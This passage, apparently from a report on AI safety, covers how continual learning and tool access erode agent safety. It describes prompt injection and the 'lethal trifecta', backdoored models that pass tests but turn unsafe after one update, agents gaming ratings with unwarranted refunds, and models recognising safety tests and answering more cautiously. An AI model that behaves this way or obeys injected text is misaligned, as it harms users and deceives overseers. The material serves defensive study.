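CodeBot might become more capable of doing harm. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and it learns about exploitation from them although nobody intended it to. The finding that it could give only limited help would then be out of date.

CodeBot might also become less willing to refuse requests. When it turns one down, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If its weights shift towards whatever satisfies users, it learns to give in to this objection. Feedback from users won't correct this, because a criminal who gets the code they wanted is as satisfied as a professional.

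More speculatively, CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests. Repeat tests would then make it look safer than it is.

Learning after release can weaken safety training because the same weights hold the model's programming skill and its tendency to refuse. Learning that improves one can damage the other. Leaving dangerous information out of the original training data also becomes less useful, since an agent that keeps learning may pick it up later.

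The initiative acknowledges that this kind of learning hasn't reached the leading models on a large scale. The closest product is probably Cursor's coding agent, which is retrained frequently. But Cursor tests each version before releasing it, so the test results need to hold only until the next version. The weakness of this approach is that the few hours between versions limit how much anyone can test.

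The initiative treats external memory as an easier case because people can delete a harmful document, which is a good reason to prefer notes in case something goes wrong. But notes also change how an agent behaves, and experiments suggest the change can be large enough to make a safety test out of date.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise when an agent tries to improve itself. They looked for it in agents that changed their memory, weights, tools or workflow (the order in which a system calls its models and combines the answers).

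In a memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B went through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% before it had any strategies, although the model's weights had not changed.

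In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow redesigned a system to score better on short programming problems. The highest-scoring design had a model write three answers independently and then combined them. When the request was harmful, the combining step sometimes favoured the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

Shao and colleagues tried to fix both systems by adding a short instruction to each. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The instruction for the workflow's combining step was to pay attention to safety.

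| System and measure | Before the change | After the change | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Redesigned workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Redesigned workflow: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions recovered only a small part of the loss. Repeating the memory experiment with irrelevant notes of the same length would be useful, because a long text about programming may itself make a model more likely to write code.

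Models that changed their own weights also became less safe. Shao and colleagues found this in every model they tested that had trained on tasks it set itself. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. One agent trained to operate a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself.

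Memory can change behaviour much more suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped at round 60.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent had a memory of past actions and the ratings they received. Even leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the ratings against the interests of the customer or company in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent advised someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. The same models never made such choices without the memories. But the researchers chose the memories, so the figure measures how models handle an unhelpful history, not how often ordinary use produces one.

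In the tool experiments, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and reuse it for a more sensitive one. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

### SEABench and the problem of a fair comparison

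Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing an agent before and after learning doesn't show that learning caused a particular failure, since agents vary from run to run. In *SEABench*, they therefore paired each learning agent with one that couldn't learn. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, finances and health records. Their weights stayed frozen, but the learning agents could change one part of their harness: their standing instructions, the way they handled memory, or their tools and skills.

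Each of the 48 sequences began with five ordinary tasks, after which the agent could update itself. Five safety tests followed, with learning switched off. For example, an agent might learn to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record to prepare for a medical appointment. A later request might come from an employer, who should not see the insurance record. Every safety test could be solved without breaking any rules.

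Across three models, learning raised the share of safety-test tasks that agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The learning agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while their partners failed in none.

The zero is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers picked tests that the agent without learning passed, then revised them to find ones that the learning agent failed. A fairer comparison includes every version of a test that they tried. Across all versions, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and those without learning failed 833 (24.3%). That eight-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests still came from a search for failures, so these rates don't measure how often an assistant fails in ordinary use.

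In 514 cases only the learning agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. So learning may have prevented some failures as well as causing others, although random variation must account for part of both numbers.

Agents that could change their tools and skills failed in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that could change their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. One tool hid sensitive details by default until an agent rewrote it to hide them only on request. Failures involving standing instructions tended to come from rules that began with "always", which the agent applied where they didn't belong.

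Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of unresolved risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools and skills. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can show no sign of risk when the fault is in the tool's code.

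### How one harmless update can expose a hidden fault

In those experiments, testers could find the damage by retesting the agent after it had changed. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask whether tests before an update can establish that a model will still be safe after it. They consider black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

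Bakman and colleagues prove that a model can pass a safety test and still fail it after one more training step. A model passes if it never produces any of a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. It is robust to a set of training data if it still passes after one training step of any size on that data. They also prove that no black-box test can establish robustness, even with unlimited questions.

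The following toy model is an illustration of why. It has two weights, *a* and *b*, and computes

*f*(*x*) = *abx*

A balanced version has weights (1, 1) and a lopsided version has weights (10, 0.1). Both pairs multiply to 1, so the two versions give the same answer to every input.

Now train each version for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the correct answer is 0. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is 1 in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are

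*a*′ = *a* − 0.1*b*  and  *b*′ = *b* − 0.1*a*

| Version | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | (10, 0.1) | 1 | (9.99, −0.9) | about −8.99 |

The balanced version moves a little closer to the correct answer, while the lopsided one goes far past it. Because *ab* = 1, the new output is 1.01 − 0.1(*a*² + *b*²). The sum of squares is 2 for the balanced version and 100.01 for the lopsided one, so the new outputs are 0.81 and about −8.99. Someone who knew the update in advance could choose the weights to get a particular result. For example, weights of 7.75 and 1/7.75 would give about −5.

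The proof uses a similar construction in a large network. Whoever builds the model puts a matrix into one layer and its inverse into the next, so that they cancel in the output but not in the training step. With enough spare weights, the builder can choose the matrix so that the step makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers the builder can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare weights.

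Bakman and colleagues then built such models in practice, by a different method. They trained two small language models to behave well as they were and badly after one update on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Measure | Original model, before and after the update | Altered model, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
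| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Score on facts the model should have forgotten | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The trivia score fell because the altered model began to lie. But the effect depended on the update. The altered model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests when the 32 examples were maths problems. The method did not work when the training steps were a tenth as large.

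The researchers produced these faults deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training creates them. One of them writes in *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, that ordinary training is unlikely to do so. The original models hardly changed after the update, which is some evidence for that view.

The result matters most to a company that downloads a model from a stranger and lets it learn. The company could run a trial update and retest the model, but that would work only if the trial resembled the real updates. For example, a trial with maths problems would have missed most of the fault in Llama.

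### How might an agent's values change?

So far the evidence concerns particular failures, such as refusing less often or revealing too much. A change in an agent's values would be more serious, because it could affect everything the agent does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes three ways an agent's values could change. The post is mostly argument, supported by varying amounts of evidence.

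One way an agent can become less safe after release is by learning in situations that nobody selected for safety. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. One post suggests that similar incentives could change agents in similar ways.

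Shao and colleagues found that self-training made models less safe even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention two other cases in which training had unplanned effects. In one, rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model bring up goblins more often. In the other, training on one kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour elsewhere. But a model that refuses less often may just have forgotten when to refuse, rather than acquired different values.

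An agent might also change its values by reflecting on them. If being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, the agent may decide which comes first. An agent with memory can save that conclusion and start from it next time. The post uses AI researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they reduce many moral intuitions to a concern for welfare. The new values could be better than the original ones or much worse.

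A sceptic may object that an agent can think about how to do a task without asking whether it is worth doing. The post answers that planning often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that this habit might not extend to the agent's highest goals, and that other researchers disagree about how likely that is. It cites no experiment in which saved reflections changed an agent's values, so for now the case rests on reasoning and comparison with people.

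Finally, values could spread between agents through shared memory. Several copies of Claude Code can already read the same CLAUDE.md file while they work on one project. The post cites AI safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on.

The closest evidence on whether a persona could spread between agents comes from chatbots that adopted personas and persuaded users to post text online that helped other people elicit the same personas. These cases suggest that a chatbot can encourage the spread of its persona, but because people did the copying, they do not suggest that a persona would take hold in agents that merely share a memory.

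### Notes and weight changes compared

According to the post, all three possibilities are much more dangerous if nobody can read what the agent has learned or limit how far it changes. This is a reason to prefer agents that learn by keeping notes over agents that learn through weight changes, though notes are easier to copy.

| | Notes and other text | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | People can read what the agent recorded | People can't read the lesson from the numbers |
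| Reversibility | People can delete one note | A developer can restore an earlier version, but loses everything the model has learned since |
| Copying | Anyone with the files can give them to another agent | Copying requires access to the weights, but a provider can send one update to every user |

People may not notice a problem even when they can read what the agent has changed. The user of the SEABench assistant could have opened the rewritten tool, but would have had to read the code and understand what the new default meant. A rule such as "always include full details" also looks harmless until the agent writes to the wrong person.

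Deleting a note may not be enough either, because the agent may have written other notes that depend on it. Restoring the whole store from an earlier date is safer, but it also removes some useful notes.

Text may be more dangerous mainly because it is easy to copy. If a few files contain everything that makes an agent behave as it does, the agent could start another like itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. Hidden memory shared by many agents is still a greater worry, according to the post.

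Memory that people can read can also make an agent safer. A monitor can examine what the agent has retained as well as what it is doing now. An agent that remembers its past actions may explain them better, if it is honest. And if developers can update an agent quickly, they can correct a fault soon after someone discovers it, instead of waiting for the next release.

### Can weight updates preserve safety?

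Some of the concern about weight updates may come from experiments with badly chosen training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless collection of instructions. With settings like those in earlier studies, the trained model gave unsafe responses to 16% of harmful requests. With smaller training steps and more examples per step, the figure fell to under 5%, and the model was about as useful.

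They reduced it further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

average(*t*) = *η* × average(*t* − 1) + (1 − *η*) × weights(*t*)

An exponential moving average of the model's weights starts at the original weights and changes slowly, so it retains more of the safety training. This works well for one round of training, but an agent that never stops learning would gradually lose the protection. After *n* steps, the original weights' own share of the average is *η*ⁿ, where *η* is the fraction of the average kept at each step. If *η* is 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

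Kim and colleagues used small models, and their 16% and 5% figures come from a simple check that counts an answer as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase. Still, their results show that a loss of safety after training on harmless data isn't an inevitable result of updating weights.

Other methods come from research on catastrophic forgetting. A developer can keep a set of safety examples and mix them into each update. Gradient episodic memory, which Kim and colleagues describe, instead adjusts any update that conflicts with the stored examples. It prevents the dot product of the old and new gradients in the earlier formula for forgetting from becoming negative, so a small step shouldn't make the model worse on those examples.

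These methods suit safety training fairly well, because the developer already owns the examples and doesn't have to store users' private data. But they protect only the behaviour the examples cover. If no example involves someone who falsely claims to be a security professional, CodeBot could keep all its other refusals and still learn to comply when someone makes that claim.

### Drift bounds, logs and repeated tests

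The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds as one response. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation.

Choosing a limit on how far the weights can move is difficult because the same distance can change one model's behaviour more than another's. In the toy example, the balanced version's weights moved by a distance of about 0.14 and its output changed by 0.19. Moving only the smaller weight of the lopsided version by the same distance would change its output by 1.4.

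A developer could instead measure changes in the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. This is closer to what people care about, but an average can hide a rare but serious change. If a model's answers change completely on one request in 10,000, the average change is only 0.01%, even if that request is for help with a weapon. So a drift bound needs separate limits for the most dangerous kinds of request.

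The developer also has to compare each new version with the one that evaluators tested. A model that updates every five hours can go through 34 versions in a week. If each scored 0.1 percentage points lower on safety than the one before, no comparison between consecutive versions would look alarming, but the model would lose 3.4 points by the end of the week. Such comparisons could miss the kind of gradual decline that Shao and colleagues found during self-training.

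Another proposal is to log what a model learns and when. If the model learns by writing notes, an ordinary history of changes to the files records most of this. If its weights are updated, a log would help investigators find the update after which a problem began, provided the developer also kept the earlier versions. People couldn't always use the log to spot a problem beforehand. The update that set off the fault in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* used 32 harmless instructions, so logging them would not have revealed the danger.

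Repeated testing is the most direct remedy, and it is practical when everyone uses the same model. Testers can work on a copy with learning switched off, as Das and colleagues did, so that the deployed model doesn't learn from the test. To be 95% confident that a model responds harmfully to fewer than one in a thousand requests of some kind, a tester must send it about 3,000 random requests of that kind and get no harmful response. But if a million people each had an agent that had learned different things, testing every agent once would take about three billion requests.

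The initiative also hopes researchers will be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after each update, for example to see whether the parts that produce refusals are intact. This could be quicker than asking the model thousands of questions and might reveal damage before its behaviour changes. But current methods for studying those mechanisms assume the model stays fixed.

### Testing where an agent is heading

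Because nobody can test every agent after every change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study trajectories, the ways a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience. Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox for a long time with ordinary, difficult and malicious simulated users. They would pause the learning at intervals and test each copy. For CodeBot, this might show how many months of polite objections it takes before the agent does something it had refused to do.

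The same runs would provide data to train a predictive monitor. The monitor would estimate how an agent will behave after receiving its next requests, based on those requests and the agent's current state. It could warn the developer before an agent became unsafe, whereas an output filter can react only after the agent produces something harmful.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that small differences between agents may grow quickly, as they do in weather systems. If a difference doubled with every session, one of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten sessions, and long forecasts of the agents' behaviour would be useless. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation may be a mild example, since one well-rated refund seems to have changed its later behaviour.

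An agent may also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. Testers can confirm that a bad pattern exists by seeing it once, but they can't rule one out, however many runs go well. Tests are also hard to make realistic. Testers can write an artificial memory as long as a real one, but it is hard to imitate months of events that each depended on the last.

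Developers could reduce these problems by designing agents that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that brings two slightly different agents closer together when they have the same experience. If each update shrank the difference by 10%, about a third of it would remain after ten updates. Developers could also limit how much experience an agent accumulates before someone checks it, or add a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer predict the result.

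Pacchiardi and colleagues present this as a research programme and recommend starting with the agents that exist now. The basic steps are already possible for an agent that learns only through notes. A developer can copy the agent's files into a sandbox, run the safety tests there, and restore an earlier set of files if the results are worse. A personal assistant's files may include the user's emails and medical appointments, so the user would have to let the developer read them or run the tests at home.

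## What changes when a model can call external tools?

A personal assistant that has learned to share too much can leak its user's secrets only if it can send them to other people. Its tools give it that ability, and a developer can add or remove tools without changing the model.

### From request to action

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Let Maria know I'll be ten minutes late." The model writes a tool call:

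```
{"tool": "send_email",
 "to": "maria@example.com",
 "subject": "Running late",
 "body": "I'll be there ten minutes late. Sorry!"}
```

The harness first checks that a tool called send_email exists and that the request has the right fields. If the address is missing, the harness returns an error and the model can try again. Next the harness applies its permission rules, as it does to the login agent's commands.

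If the request passes, the harness adds the user's access token, a kind of temporary password, and sends both to the email provider. The model never needs to see the token. The provider replies with a confirmation or an error, which the harness passes back to the model.

A model learns the result of a tool call only from the tool's reply. If the connection fails after a messaging provider has sent a message but before the confirmation arrives, the model may send it again. Developers can prevent this by giving each request an identifier, so that the provider ignores duplicates.

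### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each service, so connecting 10 agents to 20 services would take 200 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, reduces that number to 30, one for each agent and one for each service.

The connector for a service is a program called an MCP server. When a session starts, the harness gets the list of tools from each server and adds their names, descriptions and fields to the model's list. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the call to the right server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

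MCP makes tools easy to combine but doesn't make the combinations safe. A user can install an email server from one company and a web search server from another, although neither company has considered what an agent could do with both. The tool descriptions also enter the context window, so whoever writes a server can influence the model before it uses any tool. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but under MCP's specification, harnesses should not rely on such labels unless the server is trusted.

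### Narrow and general tools

Some tools only read, for example by searching a mailbox or opening a file. Others write, which includes sending, editing, paying and deleting. A tool that seems only to read may also be able to send. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that any tool that can request a web page can also pass information to whoever runs the site.

The range of things a tool can do also matters. A narrow tool such as send_email only sends email, while a shell can run almost any program on the computer and a browser is nearly as general. Anthropic notes that browser agents can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. If the user is logged in to their accounts, an agent can use these actions to do most of what the user can do online.

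A general tool can undo a limit that a developer has expressed as a list of permitted tools. Let *E*(*t*) be the set of effects that tool *t* can have. An agent with several tools can produce at least every effect in the union of their sets. If the agent has a shell with network access and the user's mail password, then

*E*(send_email) ⊆ *E*(shell)

so removing send_email from the list leaves the union unchanged. The agent can still send email by running a command.

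Tools can also do more together than separately. For example, an agent without a shell can still run any code it writes if it can edit files and run a project's tests, because a test is a program.

A developer who wants to stop an agent that runs programs from sending email has to restrict what those programs can reach, by withholding the mail password and blocking network access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists sandboxing and configurable network access among the product-level protections, separately from the model's safety training.

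### Can models use general tools well?

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which gives agents tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice and checks the results with scripts. When Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

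The two results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the benchmark, and the recent one is the developer's own. Scoring rules also vary. Some researchers report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a shell, gives credit for a task only if all of its automated checks pass. Anthropic's table also shows Fable 5.2 scoring lower than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another benchmark, AutomationBench, with 51.4% against 53.9%.

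METR's time horizons are useful evidence of what agents can do with a shell, because agents do most of METR's software tasks by running commands. The best agents can now finish some tasks that would take a person days.

Models can operate the tools that give access to nearly everything on a computer, so the limits on their agency are now mostly chosen by the people who deploy them. If an assistant can't send email, probably nobody gave it the tool or password. But ShellBench suggests that even with access, it would often fail to send the right emails. People also commonly withhold the tool because models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

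### How prompt injection works

Suppose the email assistant can read its user's private mail, receive messages from strangers and send replies. A stranger sends a message that asks the assistant to forward something private. When the assistant checks the inbox, the harness puts this message in the same context as the user's own request. If the model treats the stranger's text as an instruction, it writes a valid tool call, and the harness carries it out with the user's credentials. The attack doesn't require any fault in the harness or the email software.

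Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that models will follow any instructions that reach them because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". He named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database treats text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and asks whether it can be defined precisely.

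A developer can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in an email, because users often want the agent to follow such instructions, as in "Do what Maria asks in her last message." *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action should trace back to an authenticated user, who may delegate some trust to a text such as a recipe. The agent could then follow the recipe, but only within the scope the user delegated. This standard is sensible, but someone or something still has to judge whether a particular line in Maria's message falls within that scope.

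### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The theft from the email assistant depends on three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the agent has no private data to reveal, never receives the stranger's instruction, or has no way to send the data out.

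Willison worries that MCP encourages users to assemble this combination without noticing. In 2025, researchers found all three conditions in GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone could file, access private code and publish proposed changes. He says companies promptly fixed almost all such problems in their own products, usually by blocking the route data could take out. But they can't do this for tools that users combine themselves.

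Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it also covers damage that reveals no data, such as when a stranger persuades an agent to delete an inbox.

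Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and each way of satisfying it makes the assistant less useful:

| What the developer removes | How the assistant changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without real mail | Help with the real inbox |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted people, or after approval | Time spent approving drafts |

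Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading the request. Accepting messages only from trusted senders isn't a complete safeguard either, since a friend may forward a stranger's message.

Memory also creates a problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. An assistant might read a stranger's message on Monday and save a note about it. On Tuesday, a new session loads the note as if the assistant had written it from its own knowledge, so untrusted text enters a session that seemed to have none. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that takes away some of an agent's tools when it reads untrusted content and returns them in a new session, which is safe only if the new session carries over no untrusted text. *SPA* (2026) deals with the memory problem by never showing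 stored results to the model that plans the agent's actions.

### How well do current models resist?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the security company Gray Swan published the results with the British and American government institutes that test AI.

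A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because attackers can try again. In another Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts had been independent, the figures for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%, so the model evidently resisted far more reliably in some situations than in others.

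Newer models do better. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results below from Anthropic's system card, a report that accompanies a new model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the December results, which come from Gray Swan's public tracker.

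| Model | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December |

The attacks may have changed between July and December, so small differences between the two sets mean little. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting injection in every test. But in other agent tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so a model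 that resists injected instructions won't necessarily refuse a malicious user's requests.

A model's vulnerability to attack also depends heavily on which tools it uses. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Browser agents have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios.

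Other tests are much less reassuring. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and each model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Both benchmarks come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in alarming results. Results also vary too much between tests for any single figure to show how likely a deployed agent is to be safe. Attackers adapt, whereas a fixed test contains only the attacks its designers thought of. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

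Even the best results in the table leave substantial risk at scale. If attackers made 15 attempts against each of 100,000 users and succeeded against 2%, they would hijack 2,000 assistants. Willison wrote in 2025 that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since no model resists every attack, developers also try to limit the damage a hijacked agent can cause. An old principle for this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that sorts mail needs permission to read and label messages but not to send them.

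Short-lived credentials limit how long those permissions last. A token that expires after 15 minutes gives a thief far less time to use it than a password that lasts a year. The security company Sophos describes software that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system enforce a list of what the agent may use that the model can't override. But these protections work only when they are turned on. OpenClaw, for example, runs tool calls in isolated containers only if the user enables this, and its documentation warns that the containers are "not a perfect security boundary". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes combining sandboxes with monitoring and other safeguards.

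### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses a layer outside the model to separate instructions from data. It builds on Willison's earlier two-model design, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

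In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anything opens an email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Maria the address of Saturday's party, which the venue has emailed. The plan might look like this:

```
mail = search_email(from="venue")
address = quarantined_model("Find the street address", mail)
send_email(to="maria@example.com", body=address)
```

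An instruction hidden in the venue's message could make the quarantined model return a false address. It couldn't add a second email or change the recipient, because the plan already sets how many emails are sent and to whom. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a developer can set a policy that stops private data from going to anyone without permission to see it.

Protecting agents with CaMeL reduces the number of tasks they complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using teams of agents in which one delegates work to others. With CaMeL on each agent, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 87.5% to 82.1% and Claude Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. Across five models, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points.

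Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. A request such as "deal with anything urgent in my inbox" is especially hard for CaMeL to handle, because the right actions depend on the contents of the messages.

On a separate prompt injection benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. So adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks completed without improving security on this benchmark. The argument for using it anyway is that CaMeL doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only reflect which attacks the benchmark includes.

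CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent delegates to another, because text that the first read as data can reach the second as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by passing data between agents through a separate channel. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the average success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a subtler problem with CaMeL. If a program sets a marker only when an email mentions an illness, even an unset marker reveals that the email doesn't mention one. CaMeL doesn't treat the unset marker as depending on the email.

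CaMeL is much harder to apply to general tools. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, note that send_email(to, subject, body) has a clear meaning, whereas click(x, y) might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A planner that can't see the screen has to plan for everything that might appear there. Plans for computer use contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five calls and four branches for an email-style benchmark. On OSWorld, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also display a fake button that led the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan.

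### Reversible actions and dry runs

Developers can also design tools so that people can undo mistakes, whether an attacker or the model causes them. An email assistant can move messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and hold outgoing mail for ten minutes before sending it. The login agent can work on a separate copy of the project, which the programmer merges or discards. Only a small share of tool calls are irreversible, and designs like these reduce the number of actions that need approval in advance.

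A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. If the user asks the assistant to delete old newsletters and the dry run lists 3,400 messages instead of the expected 30, the mistake is obvious before anything is deleted. The inbox may change between the dry run and the real run, so the harness should delete the listed messages instead of repeating the search.

As with restoring a checkpoint, none of this can take back a secret that has already reached a stranger.

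### How tools can make an agent safer

Taking tools away can also make an agent less safe. A model without a calculator has to produce the digits of a long multiplication one token at a time and may get some wrong. A model that can't look up a price or a law has to rely on its frozen weights, which may be out of date. A model that retrieves the information can also name the document, so the user can check the answer. Retrieved text can contain prompt injections, but a developer can reduce that risk by restricting the agent to sources that strangers can't edit.

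Tool calls also leave a record. The harness can save each request with its time and result, so an investigator can later list every message the assistant sent outside the company. If a user acts on a chatbot's bad advice by hand, there may be no record linking the advice to the action. A log entry for send_email shows who received what, but an entry for click(412, 230) means little without a screenshot.

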